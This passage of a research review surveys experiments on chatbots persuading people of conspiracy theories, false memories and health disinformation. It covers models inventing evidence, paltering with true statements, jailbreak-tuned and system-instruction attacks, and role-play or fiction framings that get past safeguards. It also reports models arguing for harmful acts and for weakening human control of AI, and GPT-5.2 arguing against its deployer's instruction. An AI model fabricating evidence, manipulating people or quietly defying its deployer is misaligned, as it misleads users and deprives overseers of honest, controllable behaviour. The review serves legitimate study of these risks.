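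Participants noticed some of the errors. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, they rejected false answers more often than true ones, and in the second experiment they rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the others. But this didn't make them more sceptical on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them.

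A good record did not make people significantly more likely to accept a human adviser's answer. In the fourth experiment, where everyone saw the correct answers, participants accepted a human's last answer 51 per cent of the time after a perfect record and 45 per cent after a mixed one. For GPT-5, the figures were 90 and 55 per cent. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, or the human advisers may have explained even their correct answers badly. People also trusted the model from the start, so feedback mostly reduced their trust when it was wrong.

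The quiz by Liu and colleagues had a more hopeful result, because people became somewhat more resistant even though they learned the correct answers only at the end. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each successive question. There was no clear fall when Claude argued for right answers, or when the persuader was human. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were also less likely to follow Claude later, with compliance falling from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent.

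Differences between the studies could explain this. The quiz had ten questions instead of five, paid for correct answers, and included many questions that most people could answer, which made it easier to notice the model's false claims. The puzzles were hard enough that people's confidence often misled them. Discussing a disputed theory with a chatbot is probably more like the puzzles, because people are unlikely to know the subject well and nobody shows them the correct answer afterwards.

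### False explanations and false memories

A model can also mislead people without a back-and-forth conversation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied short written explanations in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. The statements were either news headlines or trivia. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written in advance.

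Half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it supported the wrong verdict. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation labeled the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour supporting an abortion rights campaign. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts alone did. Danry and colleagues also found them more persuasive than honest explanations.

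This is one of the few results to suggest that falsehood has an advantage, but there are reasons for caution. If people had mostly rated the headlines correctly at first, honest feedback had less room to change their minds, as in the quiz. The researchers also ranked the model's explanations and kept only some of the best, so the results don't show how persuasive its typical output would be. At least one trivia item appears to have its labels reversed. The researchers list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The headlines are a better test, because the researchers patterned the headline explanations on professional journalists' fact-checks and followed fact-checking procedures to verify them.

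Explanations were less convincing when their reasons didn't logically support the verdict. This offers only limited protection against falsehoods, because a false explanation can be logical if its premises are invented. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were not reliably protected either.

The conspiracy studies and the puzzles test whether a model can change people's beliefs about things they haven't seen for themselves. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can change what people remember reading. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию*, a Russian-language news report, describes the procedure. The 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, then did a short distraction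 task. One group of 36 had no contact with an AI. The other four groups of 36 either read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot, and the AI was either accurate or mixed false details with real ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about the article's content, five of which concerned false details.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest accurate ones. They were also less sure of their accurate memories. Those who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. As with the hints in the puzzle experiments, conversation had more effect than static text, but here it made people's memories less accurate.

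An earlier experiment found something similar with questions in place of statements. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), researchers showed 200 people a video of a crime, then questioned some of them in interviews that included five misleading questions. A chatbot that could respond freely produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as a written survey with similar misleading questions. The researchers suggest that the chatbot reinforced people's errors by confirming and repeating them and explaining why they mattered.

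Participants in both experiments had just seen the true account, in an article or a video, but this was not enough to protect them from a few false details. However, the conditions of the article experiment favoured the chatbot. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation in conversations* points out that the experiment measured only immediate recall of a text that had no particular importance to the participants. They also had only one source of information, whereas people outside an experiment can compare several and check the points that matter to them.

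## How does a model make a false claim convincing?

The experiments gave participants little time to check what the chatbot wrote. In the first three bunking studies, a typical conversation lasted between five and six minutes. In that time, the model made about 35 claims, including 12 or 13 concrete statements about the conspiracy theory that someone could in principle look up. That is roughly one checkable statement every 25 seconds, while the participant was also reading and typing.

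Models can argue as effectively for a false theory as against it. Costello and colleagues think this is because the models persuade with a large supply of apparent facts, which people can't check during the chat.

### Why the number of claims matters

Research on political persuasion supports the first part of this account. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments that randomly gave models one of eight strategies for persuading 76,977 adults in the UK. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3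 points for each extra claim.

Taking the facts away usually weakens a model's argument. Of the changes tested in *Just the facts*, only telling the model to persuade without evidence substantially reduced the effect of debunking. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) told some models to avoid facts in conversations before Canada's 2025 election. Models arguing for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, then raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 without that instruction. But the instruction made no detectable difference to voting intentions when the model argued for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or in a similar experiment before Poland's presidential election.

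*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Even after the researchers coached the debaters, the models were 4.1 points more persuasive. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage disappeared.

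The same experiments also suggest that listeners can't tell which claims are true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. If listeners had been ignoring the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", with a correlation of 0.05. People were as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

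Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items on it.

Newer models may supply more claims. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made 2.01 checkable claims per message, about 2.9 times as many as the models in the *Levers* experiments. Both studies used the same persuasion prompt and some of the same issues, so the newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but the researchers did not compare the models under controlled conditions.

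Participants in the bunking experiments also seemed to value the information. In Study 1, they rated the amount of new information at 6.2 out of 10 after bunking and 5.1 after debunking. They rated the bunking model's arguments as stronger and the two models as about equally unbiased. These ratings may partly reflect agreement, because participants had named a theory they already found somewhat credible and only the bunking model argued for it.

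### How the researchers measured accuracy

To find out how much of this information was true, Costello and colleagues built an automated fact-checking pipeline with four steps:

1. A small model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family splits each message into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions, advice and rhetoric.
2. The same model sorts the claims into six categories and keeps only those specific enough to check. It would keep a claim that a laboratory found barium in an air sample, for example, but drop a claim that powerful people have secrets.
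3. It then labels each claim as supporting or opposing the participant's theory, and as either asserting the theory itself or offering evidence about it.
4. Sonar Pro, a model from the search company Perplexity that can look things up on the live web, rates the claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). This rating is the claim veracity.

The researchers averaged the ratings of the claims that supported the side the model was arguing, and counted any claim rated below 40 as false. They checked 95,707 claims from the first three studies and 31,769 from the fourth. They had not preregistered this analysis.

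The main weakness is that models are grading other models. There is some evidence that this works, since ratings by an OpenAI model with web search correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers in the *Levers* experiments. Other results are less reassuring. *Fact-check?* (2026) compares verdicts on social media posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, with Perplexity's. Among the posts Perplexity could resolve, it confirmed 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. In a separate study by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 57.9 per cent of the time. The studies used different posts and categories, so the gap is only suggestive, but models that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) also found significant weaknesses in fact-checking by language models, especially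 on factual statements, which are what the pipeline rates.

Claims about conspiracy theories may be particularly hard to grade. A grader might rate a true claim as false because it concerns an obscure document that a web search doesn't find, or because it supports a notorious theory. Both mistakes would make bunking look less accurate than it was. The model that labelled the claims also knew which side the persuader was supposed to argue. These problems could easily produce a difference of one or two percentage points, but probably not one as large as in Study 2, where 22.8 per cent of bunking claims and 4.5 per cent of debunking claims were rated false.

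### Did models that lied more persuade more?

The jailbreak-tuned model in Study 1 made false claims more often on both sides, in 26.5 per cent of cases when bunking and 11.8 per cent when debunking. The standard GPT-4o in Study 2 was also free to invent evidence, but it rarely made false claims when debunking. It presumably had enough real evidence against most of the theories, since the same kind of fact-check rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

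Arguing for a conspiracy theory (bunking) was about as persuasive as arguing against one (debunking), despite the difference in accuracy. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points in Study 1 and 11.9 points in Study 2, while debunking lowered it by 12.1 and 12.9 points. Roughly three-quarters of the claims the models made in favour of the conspiracy theories were not false by the researchers' definition.

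Study 4 used four newer models, also with permission to invent evidence. They differed enormously in how often they did.

| Study | Model | False claims when bunking | Change in belief when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o | 26.5% | +13.6 points |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
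| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually argued against the theory, so its result is little evidence about whether promoting a theory honestly works. Among the other three models in Study 4, Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least, while Claude made the fewest and raised it the most. But the estimates are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for Claude and Gemini overlap slightly. Gemini also did not try to promote the theory in about 12 per cent of its conversations, which probably reduced its average effect.

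These three models lied more than GPT-4o and also persuaded more, which gives the opposite impression. But they also wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as the standard GPT-4o, and were better at debunking, lowering belief by 17 to 25 points. Greater length or skill could explain why they did better at both persuading and debunking.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of lying, because the models differ in many other ways. To do that, researchers would need to randomly assign the same model to lie or tell the truth while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. In the nearest attempt, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers explicitly told Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive than under the standard instruction to use information, a difference that could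 be due to chance. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

*Levers* also found that inaccurate claims did not make a model more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. The researchers think inaccuracy may be a by-product of producing so much information. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones. When told to concentrate on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate.

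These results come from arguments about policy, where both sides usually have real evidence to cite. Someone arguing for a conspiracy theory usually has far less, so a ban on lying might matter more there.

### What happened when the model had to be accurate

Study 3 tested such a ban, the truth constraint, on both sides. The system prompt told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

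The model largely followed the instruction. The average veracity of its bunking claims rose from 67.5 in Study 2 to 85.6, and the share of false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Debunking changed much less because it was already fairly accurate. Its average veracity rose from 87.0 to 89.9, and its share of false claims fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent. GPT-4o could therefore tell true claims from false ones well enough to avoid most of the false ones when told to.

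Bunking now raised belief by only 4.55 points, about a third of its earlier effect. Debunking still lowered belief by 10.98 points, and the change from its earlier effect was small enough to be due to chance.

One reason is that the model tried to argue for the theory in only 85.2 per cent of the bunking conversations, compared with 97 per cent in Study 2. Costello and colleagues read 60 of the conversations in which it hadn't tried, and found that it had often begun to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

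The other reason is that bunking became less persuasive even when the model did try. In those conversations, it kept 64 per cent of its effect in Study 2 and 57 per cent of its effect in Study 1. Both figures imply a rise of about 7.7 points. Averaging over the conversations in which the model tried and those in which it didn't gives

0.852 × 7.7 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.4 points,

which is close to the measured 4.55. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model debunked instead. On these figures, though, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it. Had the model always argued for the theory, bunking would have raised belief by about 7.7 points instead of the 11.9 in Study 2. The conversations in which it didn't try took away about three more.

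This calculation is rough because the model's compliance wasn't random. It probably complied more often when a theory had some real evidence behind it. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers estimated in which debunking conversations the model would have complied if told to bunk instead, and compared those with the bunking conversations in which it did comply. Debunking was still 3.1 points more effective, but the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 6.1 points.

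Another limitation of Study 3 is that its participants were recruited separately from those in Study 2 and were about 11 years younger on average. But if younger people were simply harder to persuade, debunking should have weakened too.

The number of claims is probably not the only thing that matters. The model made about 12 checkable claims about the theory in Study 3 and 12.6 in Study 2, yet its bunking was much less persuasive in Study 3. The invented claims may have been the most useful ones, since a leaked memo that names the plotters is better evidence than a vague coincidence. An accurate model may also have used more of its claims to argue against the theory, or expressed itself more cautiously. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the new prompt could have changed all three.

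A model instructed to be truthful can also mislead people when its information is wrong. In a commentary on the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

### Misleading people with true statements

The constrained model still raised belief in theories that were mostly false, although it made few false claims. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

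Suppose a town changes its water supplier, and a chatbot tells a resident that the new supplier employs the mayor's brother. It adds that the council stopped publishing its monthly water tests two weeks after the change, and that the local hospital treated twice as many people for stomach complaints that spring as the year before. These statements are all true, and together they suggest that the council is hiding contaminated water. But the brother drives a van for the company, and the test results have moved to a national website, where they show that the water is clean. The stomach complaints came from a virus that spread across the region.

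A fact-checker would rate each of the chatbot's statements highly. The researchers distinguish local truth, which is the truth of each separate claim, from global truth, which is the truth of the conclusion the whole argument supports. Their pipeline measures only local truth, so a model can score close to 100 while arguing for something completely false.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as one of four ways models can disregard the truth, alongside empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims. It also describes a test of sincerity that compares how likely a model rates a statement to be true with whether the model asserts it. A model that palters could pass this test because it can rate every sentence it asserts as true. *JANUS* (2026) tests whether models distort facts to serve a goal. It builds on psychological research showing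 that people interpret the same information differently depending on which facts a speaker emphasises, the order of the facts and how precise the numbers are.

The bunking studies give only indirect evidence that paltering works. In each of the first three studies, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average veracity. Belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3, not far from the averages for all bunking conversations. Bunking therefore doesn't depend on large numbers of false claims.

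But even these conversations may have contained a few false claims, and one invented document could account for much of the persuasion. They may also have concerned theories with more real evidence in their favour. The files on the Kennedy assassination, for example, give an honest advocate far more to cite than is available for chemtrails. Some participants may have been persuaded simply because an AI seemed to agree with them.

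### Does confident wording help?

A model might also convince people by sounding confident. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the system prompt told the model to argue as a confident expert, whichever side it was on. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of confidence in the messages from their quiz experiment by counting hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally", which express the extreme end of a scale.

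Quiz takers were nearly eight percentage points more likely to choose the answer their persuader argued for when the persuader was Claude rather than a paid human. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this gap could be explained by other differences between Claude and the humans. Claude used maximizers more densely, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. Claude's heavier use of maximizers accounted for about 1.5 of the eight points. When the researchers analysed the three kinds of wording together with length and emotional tone, maximizers were the only feature that clearly explained any of Claude's advantage.

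The estimated effect of length was larger, at 4.8 points, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Claude's chats averaged 70 words and the humans' 14, so it is hard to separate the effect of writing more from Claude's other differences.

The researchers also counted words without considering their context, so they counted "totally" the same way in "totally certain" and "not totally certain". No one randomly assigned persuaders to use confident wording, so maximizers may be more common in messages that are persuasive for other reasons, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek, the model in their follow-up, used more maximizers than Claude but had no overall advantage over the humans. The analysis also compares models with people, so it doesn't show that confident wording helps a false argument more than a true one.

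In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were more persuasive than human persuaders even though they used fewer maximizers and boosters. The models also used fewer hedges, which could have made them sound more certain, but adjusting for all three kinds of wording did not reduce their advantage.

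## Do safety guardrails make models refuse?

A chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory only if it agrees to argue for one, and developers train their models to decline harmful requests. But in experiments by Costello and colleagues, the standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as a jailbreak-tuned version. Either OpenAI's guardrails failed or they didn't cover this kind of request. To find out which, researchers have to measure how often a model agrees to argue for a conspiracy theory separately from how much its arguments raise belief.

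### How researchers measure willingness

FAR.AI, the institute that made the jailbreak-tuned model, built a test for this purpose called the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines a persuasion attempt as any content that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Failed attempts count too, because an argument that fails with one person may succeed with another. The researchers also couldn't have measured success on the most harmful topics, because that would have meant trying to persuade real people to join a terrorist group, for example.

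The test therefore uses simulated people. GPT-4o plays someone who doubts a statement, with a belief between 0 and 20 on the 0 to 100 scale, and the model under test is told to persuade this person that the statement is true. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each reply tried to persuade, while a smaller model looks for explicit refusals. Some replies are neither, for example if the model discusses the subject neutrally. The conversations last three rounds because longer ones tend to drift off topic, and the main results come from the first reply.

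The 600 topics fall into six categories of 100 each. Two are harmless, covering plain facts (the Earth orbits the Sun) and matters of taste (cake is better than pie). The other four are controversial opinions (such as when life begins), conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control over AI, and acts that almost nobody would defend (such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking).

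To check the automated judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages themselves. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 84 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance as a share of the most it could. Their kappa of 0.66 implies a chance agreement of about 53 per cent:

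(0.84 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.66.

The human labellers agreed with one another to a similar degree, with a kappa of 0.57 on a version of the measure for more than two raters. The judge was much worse at grading how hard a model was trying, so the researchers used only yes-or-no verdicts.

Costello and colleagues use the same judge and cite the same 84 per cent, but the sample that the researchers labelled contained no conspiracy theories, so the figure doesn't directly show how well the judge handles them. The belief ratings in the bunking studies provide some reassurance, because belief rose where the judge found that the model usually tried to bunk and fell where it found that the model seldom did.

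People simulated by language models are a poor guide to how much real people's beliefs would change, because the models may not respond to arguments as humans do. This matters less when testing whether a model will try to persuade or refuse, since the simulated person only has to give the model something to answer.

### What models would argue for

Every model that Kowal and colleagues tested in 2025 argued for the harmless statements. Most also argued for nearly all the conspiracy theories, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B refused to argue for some of them. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for chemtrails, it cited rainwater containing aluminium, strontium and barium. GPT-4o had cited the same three metals to the undecided participant in Study 2. Both models probably learned this argument from the same believers, so some of the "invented"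 evidence in these experiments may predate the models.

The results for clearly harmful acts varied much more. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person in 59 of 100 cases, but it refused every time when asked directly for help with the same acts. Its guardrails evidently covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to talk someone else into it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30 per cent of cases, and several of the more cautious models almost never did.

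This gap helps explain why GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories so readily. Holding a false belief about aircraft isn't a crime, so a request to promote one is even further from the requests that developers usually train models to refuse. Removing GPT-4o's guardrails did reduce refusals on the clearly harmful topics. The standard model refused between 9 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of act, while the jailbreak-tuned version refused at most 2 per cent of the time. On conspiracy theories, the standard model almost never refused, so removing its guardrails could not reduce refusals much.

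Independent reruns gave similar results. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version of the test in a public collection of AI evaluations, includes results from March 2026 for three models from 2025. On conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attempted persuasion in 100 per cent of its first replies, Claude Sonnet 4 in 79 per cent and o4-mini in 13 per cent. On clearly harmful acts, the rates were 10, 3 and 0 per cent. A model that rarely argues for clearly harmful acts can still argue for almost any conspiracy theory.

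Begmuratov's *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs* ran part of the test on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The models agreed to argue for 85 to 100 per cent of 100 conspiracy statements. This was a five-week training project without peer review, but its results are in line with the others. Begmuratov also found that the safety training of small models worked less well in languages with little training text, such as Uzbek.

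Guardrails may weaken even when nobody intends to remove them. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a variant of the test in which the model is not told to persuade. After the researchers trained a small open-weight Qwen model on examples of harmless persuasion, its score rose from 23 to 59 per cent on conspiracy theories, but only from 0 to 4 per cent on clearly harmful claims. The trained model often took a firm position for or against a claim, so the higher score on conspiracy theories may include conversations in which it argued against them. Still, training a chatbot to sell things might also make it more opinionated about other subjects.

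#### Newer models became more cautious, except Google's

Kowal and colleagues shared their early results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They later found that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to argue for the clearly harmful acts much less often. Its rate of attempts fell by about 50 percentage points for physical violence and for the sexual abuse of minors. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 hardly ever argued for any of these acts.

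Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, then tested three newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for clearly harmful acts in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in nearly all cases, compared with 35 per cent for its predecessor, and still did so in 75 per cent when the instruction was worded more plainly. Google had also reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate people than its earlier models, but found no evidence that it was better at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues point out that Google's measurements were too imprecise to rule out an improvement.

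How often Gemini argued for the clearly harmful acts also depended on a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. Gemini argued for about 90 per cent of them at the low setting and about 25 per cent at the high setting. The setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control of AI. Earlier flagship models had almost never refused such requests. Both newer models refused nearly all requests to promote violence, so developers can train models to decline requests for harmful persuasion. At the start of 2026, they had mostly not done so for conspiracy theories.

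### Compliance in the conspiracy studies

Costello and colleagues used the judge to measure compliance, the share of conversations in which the model tried to persuade in the instructed direction. The judge assessed the model's first substantive reply, because that reply shows most clearly whether guardrails blocked the attempt.

| Study | Model | Conversations in which the model tried to bunk |
|---|---|---|
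| 1 | Jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o | 97% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 97% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 85.2% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 94% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |

When asked to debunk, the models complied at rates of 98 per cent or more in each of the first three studies. In Study 4, the researchers used all four models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and kept each developer's default safety settings. The prompts, like those in Studies 1 and 2, allowed the models to invent evidence. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study, so the 88 per cent figure covers both versions.

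Claude's result is the most surprising of these. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15 to 20 per cent of the time on such topics in the APE, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to bunk in 97 per cent of its conversations in Study 4. The two tests differ in too many ways for this to show that Anthropic loosened its guardrails. For example, the simulated person in the APE starts out doubting the statement, while people in Study 4 were undecided and had just explained why they thought the theory might be true. A model may be more willing to argue for a theory that the listener already half believes.

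### What GPT-5.2 did instead

When instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 explicitly declined in 15.6 per cent of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent. On average, belief in their theory fell by 14.0 points among people in this group (confidence interval 10.6 to 17.4).

The average hides very different conversations. Suppose that people's beliefs stayed the same when the model declined, and did not fall when it argued for the theory. The conversations in which it argued against the theory must then have lowered belief by at least

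14.0 / 0.625 ≈ 22 points.

If GPT-5.2's attempts at bunking raised belief by 12 points, as the standard GPT-4o's did, belief would have to have fallen by about 26.5 points when it argued against the theories. Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when instructed to debunk. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have argued against the theories about as effectively as models that had been asked to, although the estimate depends on what happened in its other conversations.

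A model that refuses to argue for a falsehood probably leaves the person about as unsure as before, and free to try another chatbot, perhaps one marketed as uncensored, whereas a counterargument changes what the person believes. Deployers can also see an open refusal at once, but they may not notice a model arguing the other side until somebody reads the conversations.

Tests of guardrails should also count replies that neither refuse nor persuade, as the APE does. A researcher who counted only explicit refusals would have found that GPT-5.2 refused less than a sixth of the time, and might have concluded that its guardrails were weak. Among the 2025 models, Qwen3-32B often neither refused nor persuaded on harmful topics. For example, it discussed how to protect people from a crime it had been instructed to recommend.

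Costello and colleagues show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models, but they don't show why. OpenAI might have trained it to favour accuracy over a deployer's instructions, or it might have reacted to the explicit permission to invent evidence. The second explanation would fit the APE results, in which GPT-5.1 argued for most conspiracy theories when its instructions asked it to persuade and didn't mention lying. A request to lie is easier to recognise as harmful than a request to persuade. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-5.2 the same instructions with and without the permission to invent evidence.

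A model that argues against every conspiracy theory would also argue against the true ones. The automated fact-check rated only about 2 per cent of the participants' theories as true. Around 160 people in the bunking group talked to GPT-5.2, so perhaps three of them had named a true theory, far too few to show whether the model would have defended it.

### Chatbots set up to give false health information

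In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models system instructions, which a company's customers would never see, to answer health questions falsely in a formal, scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that vaccines cause autism, that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 cases.

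The researchers told the models to cite invented references from reputable sources, according to the University of South Australia (2025), where several of the researchers work. They also built a disinformation chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can share customised versions of ChatGPT, and found tools already there that gave false health advice. Natansh Modi, the lead researcher, argues that one model's partial resistance proves effective safeguards are technically possible.

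But in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers and persuaded many people when its instructions described the task as a role-playing game. Health misinformation may trigger guardrails that a quiz about the Moon landing doesn't, or the description of the task may matter more than the falsehood.

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested the ordinary public versions of six chatbots in November 2025. This time the user asked for the disinformation. The six topics included one outright conspiracy theory, that genetically modified foods are a means of population control. Thirty requests were direct, 30 asked the chatbot to play a character and 30 asked for fiction.

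| Chatbot | Direct requests | Playing a character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

The figures measure how often each chatbot presented a false claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer. Gemini never did this in response to direct requests, but it did in response to other kinds. Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, rejected every direct request in a similar test in 2023, so its protection worsened as its underlying model became more capable.

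*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports even weaker safeguards in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models produced nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested over four rounds of prompts, while a version of GPT-4o in Copilot rejected 30 per cent of the requests.

ChatGPT and Claude resisted all 90 requests in the public-chatbot test, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 bunked almost every time. The difference could come from the topic, the model version, extra filters in companies' own apps, or who gave the instructions. In the bunking studies, the instructions came from the deployer, whom developers generally want their models to trust more than an anonymous user. No one has yet tested the same false claim on the same model with instructions from a deployer and then from a user, which would show how much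 that trust matters.

### What developers' policies allow

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Models should put OpenAI's instructions before those of developers (the customers who build products with its models), and developers' instructions before users'. OpenAI describes most of the spec as guidelines that developers and users can override. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the 2025 version places the rules against lying and in favour of an objective point of view at the lower, user level, which suggests that developers could override them. That version also prohibits models from facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views, which might cover an argument about rigged elections tailored to one voter.

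OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the chain of command exists. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

On this reading, GPT-4o may have followed the chain of command more closely by arguing for conspiracy theories when a deployer asked than GPT-5.2 did by tending to argue against them. Other parts of the spec suggest the opposite. Kowal and colleagues quote a sentence stating that the assistant's intention "is never to persuade the user", and another requiring it to get facts about the world right. They conclude that arguing for false conspiracy theories contradicts the spec. One version also contains "red-line principles", in which OpenAI calls human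 safety and human rights paramount to its mission. A deployer's permission to lie might override the rule on accuracy but could hardly override a red line, so whether the spec allows a model to comply depends largely on how harmful OpenAI considers a conspiracy theory.

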